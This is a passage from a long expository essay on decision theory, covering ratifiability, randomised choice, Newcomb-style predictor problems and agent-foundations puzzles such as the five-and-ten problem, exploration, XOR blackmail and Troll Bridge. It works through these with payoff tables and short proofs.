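To explain why, Joyce asks whether the regret would be warranted, meaning that it would still be appropriate if you knew the relevant facts about the world. Regret about shooting is warranted if you have the lesion, and regret about refraining is warranted if you don't. At the balance point, the probability that you have the lesion is 25%. A miss leaves you 30 worse off and a lost opportunity leaves you 10 worse off, so the expected losses are 0.25 × 30 and 0.75 × 10, which both equal 7.5. Since the expected utilities already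 reflect these losses, Joyce thinks a separate penalty for being unratifiable would count them twice.

He holds to this even if the correlation is so strong that a person who decides to shoot becomes more than 99.9% confident that she has the lesion. Although nearly everyone who shoots misses, nearly everyone who refrains passes up an excellent chance to kill Alfred. Joyce suspects that people who find shooting obviously wrong do so partly because the case presents refraining as the status quo. He points out that some of them become less comfortable with refraining if Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people.

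The argument about warranted regret seems weaker in the two-box game. At the balance point your credence that the money is in B is 11/20, so by Joyce's test you are only 55% confident that regret about opening A would be warranted, and 45% confident that regret about opening B would be. But you are certain that the money is in whichever box you don't open, so you are also certain that any regret you come to feel will be warranted. Joyce could correctly answer that this certainty is not about either box in particular, so it gives you no reason to prefer one to the other. That answer supports the claim that the boxes are tied, but it gives less support to the claim that you can't go wrong, because you know you will open the empty box.

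### Plommer's problem of execution

Plommer tentatively accepts what Joyce says about beliefs, on grounds of consistency. Suppose you think box A is better and believe that you always do what you think best, yet are only 50% confident that you will open A. Your beliefs are inconsistent. If neither box is ratifiable, your beliefs are consistent only when the boxes look equally good, so consistency alone requires you to be at the balance point, without any maxim about regret.

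He also accepts that either pure act is then permissible, though not every randomised act is. Since no act, pure or randomised, is ratifiable in these cases, Plommer concludes that rationality cannot require ratifiability, because a person can't be obliged to do the impossible.

This does not yet explain how she gets from balanced beliefs to opening a box. In the two-box game, once her confidence that she will open A passes the balance point, each further percentage point adds $2 to B's advantage over A. When she is 90% sure she will open A, B is better by $70.

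Joyce anticipates the objection that you would reverse either choice if you could. If the choice is irrevocable, he says, you have to make it with your balanced beliefs, because what you will think afterwards is not yet available as evidence. If it is revocable, you haven't really chosen, and your wavering takes you back to the balance point. This reply is persuasive if choosing takes no time. But as Plommer observes, if Paul sees his hand moving towards the button, he should become at least somewhat more confident that he will press it, and any increase above the balance point gives him a reason to pull back.

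To avoid being stuck forever, Joyce suggests "picking", which means using a process that does not reflect the merits of the acts, such as tossing a coin that irrevocably binds you to one of them. In the shooting case, this works if neither the coin nor your obedience to it is connected with the lesion. But in the two-box game with an act predictor, tossing a binding coin is a randomised act of the kind that Plommer has shown to be worse than either pure act, so under CDT you should not break the tie this way.

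The remaining possibility Plommer mentions is resolute choice, in which a person carries out her decision even though she has come to see it as second best. You decide on A, become convinced that the money is in B, and still open A. You would certainly finish deliberating this way, and you have some reason to want to finish, since A pays at least $10 and an unopened box pays nothing. But this gives you no reason to open A rather than B. When you act, B looks $90 better, and a causal decision theorist is supposed to care about that. Plommer asks why a causal decision theorist would go through with opening A, and leaves the question open.

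One could answer that resolute people do better than people who waver, since someone who resolutely opens A gets $10, while someone who wavers and opens A only some of the time averages less. This argument judges ways of deciding by the results their users can expect. A causal decision theorist who accepted it here would have to explain why she rejects the same comparison in Newcomb's problem.

### Degrees of ratifiability

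At the balance point, Joyce's view treats all the unratifiable pure acts alike. Many people think that some are worse than others, and that Paul in particular should leave the button alone. The philosopher David James Barnett proposed in 2022 that ratifiability comes in degrees. A natural measure, which need not be exactly Barnett's, is the margin by which the best alternative would beat an act once you were sure of doing it:

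| Act | Worth once you are sure of it | Best alternative | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Open B | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Open A with probability 11/20 | 5.5 | 55 | 49.5 |
| Paul presses | −94.5 | 0 | 94.5 |
| Paul does not press | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Paul presses with probability 1/22 | −4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |

Among the pure acts, this measure gives the answers that most people want. It ranks not pressing as far better than pressing for Paul, and A as somewhat better than B. In Newcomb's problem, it favours taking both boxes, which has a margin of zero, over taking one box, which has a margin of $1,000.

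Randomised acts cause trouble for this theory. If we rank them by the same measure, and compare them only with the pure acts, the balance odds come first in both problems. In the two-box game, you would give up a guaranteed $10 for an average of $5.50, only because you would be less tempted by your next best option. Paul would accept a 1 in 22 chance of pressing to reduce his margin from 4.5 to 4.3. So a theory of this kind needs either a different measure or a reason to exclude randomised acts.

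Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects to graded ratifiability for another reason, arguing that it conflicts with the platitude that you may always choose an option you know to be your best. An example from the philosopher Anil Gupta, which Joyce discusses in a note, suggests how a conflict could arise. You can smoke a cigar, a cigarette or nothing. People inclined to smoke either one would be slightly better off smoking the other and much worse off smoking nothing. People inclined to refrain would be slightly worse off if they smoked either. Refraining is the only ratifiable option, but it would be crazy for someone with a strong urge to smoke.

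The simple measure above gives refraining a margin of zero and recommends it to everyone, which is the wrong answer for the smoker. A subtler theory could forbid her to refrain. But if she refrained anyway, she would have strong evidence that she is the kind of person for whom refraining is best. The theory would then have forbidden an act that she could know was her best option as she did it. Someone who thinks the smoker shouldn't refrain may be willing to give up the platitude, or to limit it to what she knows before she chooses.

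The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended a different revision of ratificationism. He claims that it gives the right recommendations in Egan's cases, including the psychopath button and a smoking case with three options, although Egan had argued that no form of ratificationism could do this. If Paul should not press the button, a successful revision has to permit an act that fails Jeffrey's original test, since neither of Paul's pure acts passes it. Permitting such an act weakens the idea that made ratifiability attractive, that a rational decision should still be rational once you learn that you have made it.

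### The evidential answer

An evidential decision theorist has none of these difficulties with an act predictor. Opening A with probability p is worth $10p to her, so she opens A with certainty and expects $10. Once she has decided, opening A still looks better to her than opening B, and she needs no special resolve to carry out the decision. In Paul's position, she would not press the button, because any chance of pressing it would lower her expected utility.

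As with Schwarz's black and white boxes, discussed earlier, the drawback is that the agent opens A although she is sure that B contains $100. Joyce objects more precisely that she evaluates A as if she were certain to open A, and B as if she were certain to open B. At least one of these evaluations must conflict with her current beliefs, and both may. Joyce thinks she should evaluate all her options using the same set of beliefs. She can reply that she will never be in a position to open A while believing that she is 45% likely to open B, so nobody who actually opens a box holds that shared set of beliefs.

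She has trouble carrying out her choice when she faces an odds predictor. She would choose odds of opening A just below 11/20, such as 0.54, to keep the money in A. But if the draw then selects B, by her own theory she should open A instead. A host who foresees this treats her as certain to open A and puts the money in B. To average $59.40 rather than get $10, she has to bind herself to the draw or be resolute about following it.

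### Neal's button

So far we have treated randomising as something a person decides to do. Neal argues that causal reasoning can turn into randomising without any such decision. He uses a two-stage case from Ahmed called Newcomb insurance. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or both, but before seeing what is inside, you have to bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

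| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If you choose a plan for both stages at once, then whatever the forecast was, the second row beats the third and the fourth beats the first. This leaves two plans, both of which bet "wrong". If you lean towards taking one box, you should think the forecast was probably one box, which makes taking both look better. Likewise, leaning towards taking both makes taking one look better.

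Neal supposes that the organisers forbid coins and even deliberate randomising in your head. A display shows your tentative choice, "1" or "2", and you can change it by pressing a button. After many hours, a bell signals that ten minutes remain. The display then freezes at a moment you cannot judge exactly, and your choice becomes final. You have a reason to switch to "2" whenever you think you are more than 50% likely to end up with one box, and a reason to switch back whenever you think you are less likely than that. So you keep switching, and the display shows each number about half the time. The final choice is random from your point of view, although you always did what looked best at the time.

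Neal concludes that forbidding randomisation in such a case amounts to forbidding CDT. He also argues that no ordinary predictor could run the game. At the balance point, your credence that the forecast was one box is 1/2. If your final choice is independent of the forecast, the predictor is therefore right half the time, whatever odds you end up with. But the predictor must be right more than 75% of the time, or you would have no reason to bet "right" afterwards. Neal thinks that only a predictor who simulated your thoughts in detail could be that accurate. You might then be the simulation, and on that assumption he finds that taking one box and betting "right" is ratifiable and worth nearly $125, more than any randomised plan that is in balance.

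The first part of this argument depends on choosing both stages together. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, argues that a person who makes the choices at different times should not choose them together, because she controls only the current one. If she has decided on one box and expects to bet "right" later, switching to both boxes now would leave her with $25, not $175, because she would still bet "right". Taking one box is therefore stable, and she has no reason to keep pressing the button. Neal knows of this reasoning but expects many participants to choose whole plans. So his case shows that some people who reason causally would end up randomising, but not that CDT requires it.

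Schwarz also shows that a person might not carry out a randomised plan even if it is stable. Suppose she can toss a fair coin at the first stage and the predictor cannot foresee the result. If she could settle both stages in advance, she could rationally plan to toss the coin and bet "wrong". But if she makes the choices one at a time, she should still take one box and bet "right" according to the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, which selects the best of several balance points.

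The two-box game has only one stage, so Neal's button works there without this complication. You switch the display away from A whenever you are more than 55% confident of ending up with it, and the display shows A about 55% of the time. This also avoids Plommer's problem of execution, because you press only when pressing looks better and the clock determines where the display stops, so you never have to carry out a choice that looks second best. But the procedure is worth $55 only if the predictor cannot foresee where the display will stop. If it can, you average $5.50, and you would have done better to leave the display on A and take $10.

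Neal's calculation of the predictor's accuracy also applies here. At the balance point, your credence that the money is in B is 11/20. If your final box is independent of the forecast, the predictor is right with probability 11/20 when you end up with A and 9/20 when you end up with B, so it cannot be right more than 55% of the time overall. A predictor that does better against people who use the button must be foreseeing some of their presses. Neal would probably say that this again requires simulating their thoughts. That is less clear for an accuracy of 60% than for 99%, because people are bad at being random, and the rock-paper-scissors program mentioned earlier reportedly did well against human players without simulating anyone.

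## Undefined probabilities for an agent that knows its own policy

In the cases so far, you randomised because each pure act gave you a reason to prefer another. A second reason applies even when one act is obviously best. An agent that is certain what it will do may have no way to calculate what its other options are worth.

To rate an act B, EDT needs the conditional credence Cr(K | B) for each state K. The usual way to calculate a conditional probability is the ratio formula:

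Cr(K | B) = Cr(K and B) ÷ Cr(B)

If the agent is certain that it will do A, then Cr(B) is zero. Cr(K and B) is also zero, because K and B cannot be more probable than B. Dividing Cr(K and B) by Cr(B) then gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The causal formula avoids this division because it uses Cr(K), which is not conditional on the act.

Few people are this certain of their own acts, but a deterministic program that knew its own code might be, because it could work out its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. The problem therefore comes mainly from agent foundations, a field that studies how an idealised agent could reason about a world that contains it.

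### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows the harm with an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose the agent follows EDT and is certain that it will take the $5. When it tries to calculate the value of taking the $10, it gets 0 ÷ 0, and what happens next depends on how its program handles an undefined value. If the program substitutes a low number, the agent takes the $5, as it expected. Its prediction was correct, and it never sees what happens when it takes the $10, so its experience gives it no reason to change.

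Jessica Taylor points out in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that the opposite outcome is just as consistent, since the agent could be certain that it will take the $10 and assign an absurdly low value to the $5. She adds that CDT has a milder difficulty. A CDT agent takes the $10, but if it is bound to do so, it has to imagine taking the $5 as a violation of physical law, which might have consequences of its own.

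An agent can make the same mistake without using probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, but if it searches for long enough, it always does. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument goes like this:

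1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, since it knows its own program.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

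So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer example would use an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about what taking each bill leads to. If that agent tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But genuine proofs get longer when the environment is harder to predict, while spurious proofs, which are also short, hardly lengthen at all. In a more complicated world with the same payoffs, the agent could therefore find the spurious proof first.

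Demski and Garrabrant say they use the example because it exposes a gap in the theory. It is not a forecast that intelligent machines will pick up the wrong banknote. People don't have this trouble. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd belief is harmless because she still takes the $10. The agent that takes the $5 has equally odd beliefs about taking the $10, and they keep it from noticing its mistake.

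### Exploration as a repair

Perhaps no real agent is completely certain of its acts, since even a program that knows its code perfectly cannot be sure that the hardware will run it correctly. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% confident of facing the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. And if it would take the other option only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, the ratio formula gives an answer for that option, but the answer describes what a damaged agent would get.

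The more systematic repair is exploration. With a small fixed probability ε, the agent ignores its policy's recommendation and takes an act at random, so that every act keeps a positive probability. Suppose that ε is 1% and the random choice is even. If the policy recommends the $5, the agent still takes the $10 with probability 0.005, and it gets $10 every time it does. The ratio formula gives

Cr(gets $10 | takes $10) = 0.005 ÷ 0.005 = 1.

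Taking the $10 is therefore worth 10 and taking the $5 is worth 5, so the policy has to recommend the $10. Exploration still makes the agent take the $5 one time in 200, which lowers its average from $10 to $9.975.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it saw the result of the draw first and learned that it would not explore, it would again give the other act a probability of zero. An agent that learns from experience would have a related problem, because it could treat its random trials as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that if an agent becomes too sure it will take one act, it takes a different one.

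An exploring agent sometimes takes an act that it considers worse, just to keep its probabilities defined or to collect evidence. The randomising in the earlier sections was different. In the two-box game, for example, you chose odds of 11/20 because at those odds the two boxes looked equally good.

### Selten's trembling hand

Game theorists had used small random departures for a similar purpose decades earlier. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a player's plan can include a foolish move, as long as play never reaches the point where she would have to make it. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a shop next to an established one. If he stays out, he earns 0 and the owner of the established shop earns 2. If he opens, the owner can start a price war, which leaves each of them with −1, or share the trade, which gives each of them 1. In one equilibrium, the owner plans a price war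 and the newcomer stays out, so her plan doesn't reduce her earnings.

Now suppose the newcomer opens by mistake 1% of the time. Planning a price war instead of sharing then lowers the owner's average payoff by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so she should plan to share, and a newcomer who expects her to share will open.

In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) built a general test on this idea. In outline, an equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria in which every move has some small probability of occurring by mistake, as those probabilities shrink to zero. Selten's earlier definition had already excluded threats like the owner's, but he found that it left other problems in the parts of a game that are never reached. He proved that every finite game in which players forget nothing has at least one equilibrium that passes the new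 test.

The owner's plan and the agent's low opinion of the $10 both survive because they are never tested. In both cases, giving the missing act a small probability is enough to remove the error. But the newcomer's mistakes are hypothetical. Selten uses them to decide which equilibria are reasonable and then lets their probability go to zero, so players in the final equilibrium need not make any. An agent that has to learn from its own trials must actually perform the missing act. The small probability also serves a slightly different purpose in each case. The rules of the shop game specify what a price war would cost, so the owner knows where her foolish plan would lead and never has to divide by zero. But the agent in the five-and-ten problem does not know what taking the $10 would lead to.

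### How EDT comes to agree with CDT

Exploration gives an evidential agent defined values for all its acts, but it can also remove the differences between EDT and CDT. Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), in *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, describes an argument to this effect that he had been developing. Suppose that the agent knows its policy, including the exploration, and is uncertain only about the result of the random draw. Call the policy π. EDT then values an act A at

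V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A, π) × u(A, K).

If the draw is independent of the state of the world, then once the agent knows π, learning which act the draw produced tells it nothing more about K. So Cr(K | A, π) equals Cr(K | π). Since the agent already knows π, this is simply its present credence in K, and the formula becomes

V(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A, K),

which is the formula for CDT. Exploration matters to the argument because without it Cr(K | A, π) would be undefined for every act that the policy rules out.

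This is most useful for explaining where evidential reasoning gets its distinctive results. For example, suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays $1 more whatever the copy does. The two agents have the same policy but use separate random bits. Their policy is either to cooperate with probability 0.99 or to cooperate with probability 0.01.

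| What the agent knows about the policy | Chance the copy cooperates, if the agent cooperates | Chance the copy cooperates, if the agent defects | Worth of cooperating | Worth of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either policy is equally likely | 0.98 | 0.02 | $2.94 | $1.06 |
| It cooperates with probability 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | $2.97 | $3.97 |
| It cooperates with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | $0.03 | $1.03 |

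In the first row, the agent's own act is strong evidence about the shared policy, and so about the copy's act, so an evidential agent cooperates. In the other two rows, the agent already knows the policy, and its act is evidence only about how its own bits came out, which has no bearing on the copy's bits. It therefore values defecting exactly $1 more than cooperating, as a causal agent does. It cannot keep the policy in the second row, because knowing that policy makes it prefer to defect. Only the policy in the third row is stable. Two agents with that policy average $1.02 each, whereas two agents that had never worked out their policy would have cooperated.

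In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy but cannot foresee its random bits, and puts the million in the opaque box only if the policy recommends taking one box. An agent that knows its policy then knows whether the million is there. Either way, EDT agrees with CDT that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the policy has to recommend both. On the rare occasions when the agent explores by taking one box, it finds the box empty, which seems to confirm that taking both was right.

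This is consistent with the earlier finding that a follower of EDT would gain by tossing a fair coin against a predictor that foresees only odds. In that case the agent was still choosing the odds, and her choice was evidence about the box. Here her policy is already settled and known to her, and she is rating single acts under it.

By the same argument, the evidential agent no longer has an easy answer to the two-box game with a host who foresees only the odds. Once it knows its own odds, it cannot stay at 0.54, just as a causal agent cannot, and it has to settle at 11/20.

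Demski calls his argument a version of an older one in the philosophical literature. Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a rational person who is aware of her beliefs and desires gets no further evidence from her choice, so EDT and CDT agree about what she should do. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that choosing an act is different from performing it, because people sometimes slip and do the other thing. Eells's argument applies to the act only if her slips are suitably independent of the states she cares about. Demski's requirement that only the policy and an independent draw influence the act serves the same purpose.

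### When the random bits are predictable

Armendt takes a counterexample from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners with highly correlated choices each know that they may slip, and their slips are correlated too. Knowing her own mind does not help either prisoner, because a slip does not come from her beliefs and desires. With the payoffs above, suppose that each intends to defect but slips 1% of the time, and that when one slips, the other does half the time. If a prisoner cooperates, the other has a 50% chance of cooperating too, so cooperating is worth $1.50 and defecting only about $1.02. EDT again recommends cooperating, and CDT still recommends defecting.

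A predictor that foresees the exploration has the same effect. Suppose an agent in the two-box game opens A with probability 0.99 and an act predictor has filled the boxes. The agent knows its policy exactly, but its final act still reveals where the money is. EDT therefore still favours A by $10, whereas CDT values A at $11 and B at $99. The two theories also still disagree in Death in Damascus if Death foresees every move.

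The predictor does not need to be perfect. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees the final act with probability r and otherwise sees only the recommendation of the policy. If the policy recommends both boxes, taking one by exploration is worth $1,000,000 × r, compared with $1,000 for taking both. An evidential agent therefore prefers one box whenever r is above one in a thousand, so even a slight leak in the random bits can bring back the disagreement. (These figures extend Demski's argument and are not his own.)

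Demski at first thought that such problems were in some sense unfair, because they prevent an agent from finding out by experiment what its acts influence. Eells and Elliott Sober had defended EDT in a related way. They argued that standards of rational choice apply less fully when slips enforce the correlation. Armendt answers that the standards still apply as long as the person's deliberation makes some difference to what she does. His answer is convincing in the prisoners' case, where each prisoner does what she intended 99% of the time.

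Demski lost confidence in the charge of unfairness because of a problem called XOR blackmail. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly knows whether a rare disaster has struck you. He sends you a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has happened, or you will pay on receiving the letter. Suppose that the disaster has a 1% probability and that your policy is to refuse, but you pay by exploration 1% of the time. The blackmailer then has two occasions for writing:

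- The disaster has happened and you will refuse, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.
- No disaster has happened and you will pay, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

Your random bits are independent of the disaster before any letter arrives, but perfectly correlated with it once you hold the letter, because paying then means there was no disaster and refusing means there was one. EDT recommends paying if the disaster is costly enough, even though you know your policy and cannot undo a disaster that has already happened. CDT recommends refusing. Demski concluded that self-knowledge is not enough to separate an agent's acts from things it cannot control.

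In a later post, *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, abramdemski (2018) still hopes to bring the theories together, but this time he argues that CDT should move towards EDT in the predictable cases. His example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees your move first. You always get 0, although the other move would have paid 1. A causal agent that learns from repeated play ends up valuing each move at 1/2, and it keeps playing even if it could collect 1/4 by staying out. (The post names the evidential agent here, evidently by mistake.) Demski proposes that an agent's beliefs about what its acts would lead to should not contain errors that its own record could systematically correct. In this game the record shows 0 for both moves, which is also the value EDT gives them.

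A causal decision theorist can reply that the record shows only what each move yielded when she made it, and that the other move really would have yielded 1. The dispute is then much the same as the one about the merchant's coin. Demski also points out that his argument covers only acts that the agent keeps taking, since an agent has no record of the results of acts it never takes. He considers treating CDT, too, as the limit of agents that give every act a positive probability, by analogy with the trembling hand, but he admits that he has no independent reason to require this.

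### Taking conditional probabilities as basic

With exploration, the ratio formula remains the definition of conditional probability, and the agent's behaviour changes so that the formula always applies. One could instead drop that definition. In a comment on Demski's 2017 post, Daniel Kokotajlo worries that random trials may give the wrong probabilities, and asks whether it would help to treat conditional probabilities as basic and define ordinary ones in terms of them.

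Philosophers have independent reasons to consider treating conditional probability as basic. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that it hits one exact point is zero. But supposing it hits a particular point in the left half, the probability that it is in the left half is 1. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, reports that Alan Hájek and others take conditional probability as basic and think the ratio formula at best agrees with it where both apply. Easwaran also notes that decision theory needs a probability for each state conditional on every act open to the agent. An agent that is certain of its act gives its other available acts probability zero, so the ratio formula cannot supply the probabilities conditional on them.

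With basic conditional probabilities, an agent can be certain that it will take the $5 and still have a credence of 1 that it would get $10 on the supposition that it takes the $10. Demski grants that this helps somewhat, but replies that the agent must already know enough about the structure of the situation to get good answers this way. In the five-and-ten problem, if the agent gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, it can coherently have a credence of 1 in getting $10 on that supposition, or a credence of 1 in getting nothing. An agent that hasn't yet found out what the bills are worth can't tell which credence is right, though someone who has read the description of the problem can.

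Taylor's proposal is for an agent that does know the structure. She observes that the equilibrium in which the agent always takes the $5 is extremely unstable, because if the agent gives the $10 any positive probability, its estimates become exactly right. Her version of EDT therefore accepts only beliefs that are limits of beliefs in which every act has a positive probability. She proves that such an agent always takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, without ever taking the $5 as an experiment, and she compares the method to trembling-hand equilibrium.

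With more than two acts, her construction splits the choice into a series of two-way choices, each of which either takes an act or passes control to the next stage. An early stage may expect a later one to choose badly and so never pass control to it. Taylor at first thought the limits ruled this out, but according to a correction to her post, they sometimes do not.

To calculate the limits, the agent also needs a complete description of the problem, from which it can work out what would happen if it took the $10 one time in a thousand, or one time in a million. An agent without such a description has to take the $10 to find out. Demski concludes that an agent that has to learn the structure of its situation must sometimes actually explore.

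## How rare random trials misstate the results of deliberate acts

An agent that explores tries every act, but its experience of the acts its policy rejects comes only from random trials. It then uses that experience to decide whether to do those acts on purpose. In his comment on abramdemski's post, Kokotajlo objects that the result of an act often depends on why the agent did it. If you betray someone only because a random step in your program overrode your decision, she will probably forgive you and cooperate with you in future. An agent that has only betrayed people by accident will therefore expect forgiveness whenever it betrays anyone. The conditional probability it learns from exploration is well defined, but it is the wrong one to use when deciding whether to betray someone deliberately.

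### Accidental and deliberate defections

The following example, which is not Kokotajlo's, shows how this could go wrong. In each round, an agent either cooperates with a partner or defects. It explores with probability ε = 0.01, choosing each act half the time, so it defects by accident with probability 0.005. Cooperating is worth 3. Defecting is worth 5 if the partner forgives it and 0 if she doesn't. She can tell accidents from decisions, and she forgives 90% of accidental defections but only 10% of deliberate ones. An accidental defection is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average, and a deliberate one 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the agent should cooperate. EDT and CDT agree, because her reaction is an effect of the deliberate defection.

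Suppose the agent's policy is to cooperate. It then defects only by accident, so it rates defecting at 4.5. That is more than 3, and it changes its policy to defecting. It now defects deliberately with probability 0.99 and accidentally with probability 0.005, so it rates defecting at

(0.99 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 4.5) ÷ 0.995 ≈ 0.52.

That is less than 3, so the agent goes back to cooperating, and its rating of defecting rises again. This is the same loop as in the two-box game, although here nobody is predicting the agent and one act is clearly better.

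If the agent can choose odds, it settles where the two acts look equally good:

| Probability of a deliberate defection | Share of defections that are accidental | Rating of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 83% | 3.83 |
| 0.003 | 62.5% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 1.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.52 |

At the balance point of 0.003, the agent rates defecting at 3, the same as cooperating, although a deliberate defection is still worth only 0.5. The 3 is a correct average over all its defections, random and deliberate, but it is not the value of either kind.

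The loss from this mistake is small here, at 0.003 × 2.5 = 0.0075 a round, and it shrinks with ε because the balance point is always at 0.3ε. But a smaller ε doesn't improve the ratings. A cooperator rates defecting at 4.5 even if it explores once in a million rounds, because all its defections are still accidental. Ignoring the accidental defections doesn't solve the problem either, because the cooperator would then have no defections to learn from, and its rating of defecting would again be 0 ÷ 0.

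### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, random trials mislead an agent permanently. As described in the previous section, the blackmailer writes if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has struck, or the agent will pay. So an agent that receives a letter has suffered the disaster if it refuses to pay, and has not if it pays. As before, the disaster has a 1% probability, and the agent has a 1% probability of going against its policy by exploration. In this example, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and the disaster costs $1,000,000.

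With a letter in your hand, EDT therefore rates paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000. Further trials will only confirm these figures.

Suppose you follow this advice and switch to a policy of paying, with a 1% chance of refusing by exploration. In the forgiveness example, the new policy changed the ratings and drew the agent back. Here it doesn't, because a refusal still reveals a disaster. You now pay with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, at an average cost of $980.10. An agent with a policy of refusing loses an average of $9.90 to the blackmailer. The disaster strikes 1% of the time under either policy, so you lose an extra $970.20 on average for no benefit.

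This requires a blackmailer that foresees the result of the random draw. If it foresaw only your policy of refusing, it would write only when the disaster had struck. Paying by accident would then cost you another $1,000 and prevent nothing, so you would learn from your record to refuse.

At first Demski couldn't draw a causal diagram of the problem, because the letter seemed to be both a cause and an effect of the payment. He solved this by adding a variable for what the agent does if it sees the letter. That variable and the disaster determine whether the letter comes. The same variable and the letter determine whether the agent pays. No arrow runs from the payment to the disaster, so an agent that follows CDT refuses to pay. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that the extra variable could be an earlier state of the agent that the predictor has examined, and Demski agreed that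 the structure is the same.

The agent's statistics are correct here, since paying does go with no disaster in the rounds when it has a letter. A committed follower of EDT could therefore insist that the agent should pay. Demski instead concedes, in a note added to an earlier post, *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, that the case seems to involve real causal relations that an evidential agent could not discover by exploring.

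### Troll Bridge

*Musings on Exploration* describes a bridge that a troll blows up exactly when an agent's exploration step is active. Crossing safely is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.5, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth 0. An agent that initially doubts that the bridge is safe crosses only when exploring. The bridge blows up every time, so the agent comes to rate crossing at 0, even though crossing on purpose would have been safe.

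An agent that starts out trusting the bridge has an average payoff of 0.9925, compared with 0.4975 for the doubter. With the same ε as before, it crosses deliberately with probability 0.99 and by accident with probability 0.005, so it values crossing at 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.995, and keeps crossing. Both policies are stable, so an agent's initial beliefs can determine which one it ends up with.

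Demski doesn't find this version very troubling. In *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, he remarks that there is nothing wrong with refusing to put your hand in a fire that has burned you every time. He is more concerned about agents that reason logically about their own programs, because they end up refusing to cross the bridge, regardless of their initial beliefs.

In this version, crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by exploration or if the agent's system of logic is inconsistent. The agent's reasoning goes like this:

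1. Suppose I can prove that crossing is worth −10.
2. I can also prove that staying is worth 0, so I won't cross on purpose. If I do cross, either I am exploring or my logic is inconsistent.
3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing is worth −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing is worth −10, then crossing is worth −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also led to the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, I can prove that crossing is worth −10.

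The agent then refuses to cross except when exploring. Demski describes an agent that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. He says, without giving the proof, that such an agent might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, but still find this argument one day and stop crossing.

In a related version without random draws, the agent immediately takes any act that it is certain it won't take. Demski notes that the size of the loss hardly matters. If the explosion reduced utility by only a millionth of a unit, the agent would still refuse to cross, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion and so doesn't weigh a risk against the 10 it could gain.

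Agents need exploration, or some similar rule, to block spurious proofs about acts they know they won't take. But the rule gives the troll something to punish, which makes another bad proof possible. Demski later observed in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that a CDT agent can easily get past the troll. He uses "CDT" broadly, for any theory that relies on what would happen if the agent crossed instead of on a conditional probability. Such an agent need not conclude that it could only be crossing because something had gone wrong. But it still has to find out what would happen if it crossed, which it was supposed to learn through exploration.

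### Is the troll unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is a bad argument against exploration, because a troll could be designed to defeat almost any method of learning by trial. Some methods deliberately overestimate the value of untried acts, and others add a bonus for what a trial might reveal. The troll could blow up the bridge whenever the overestimate or the bonus leads the agent to cross. Even a human might never learn to cross if the bridge blew up whenever she thought, "I feel like doing something unusual."

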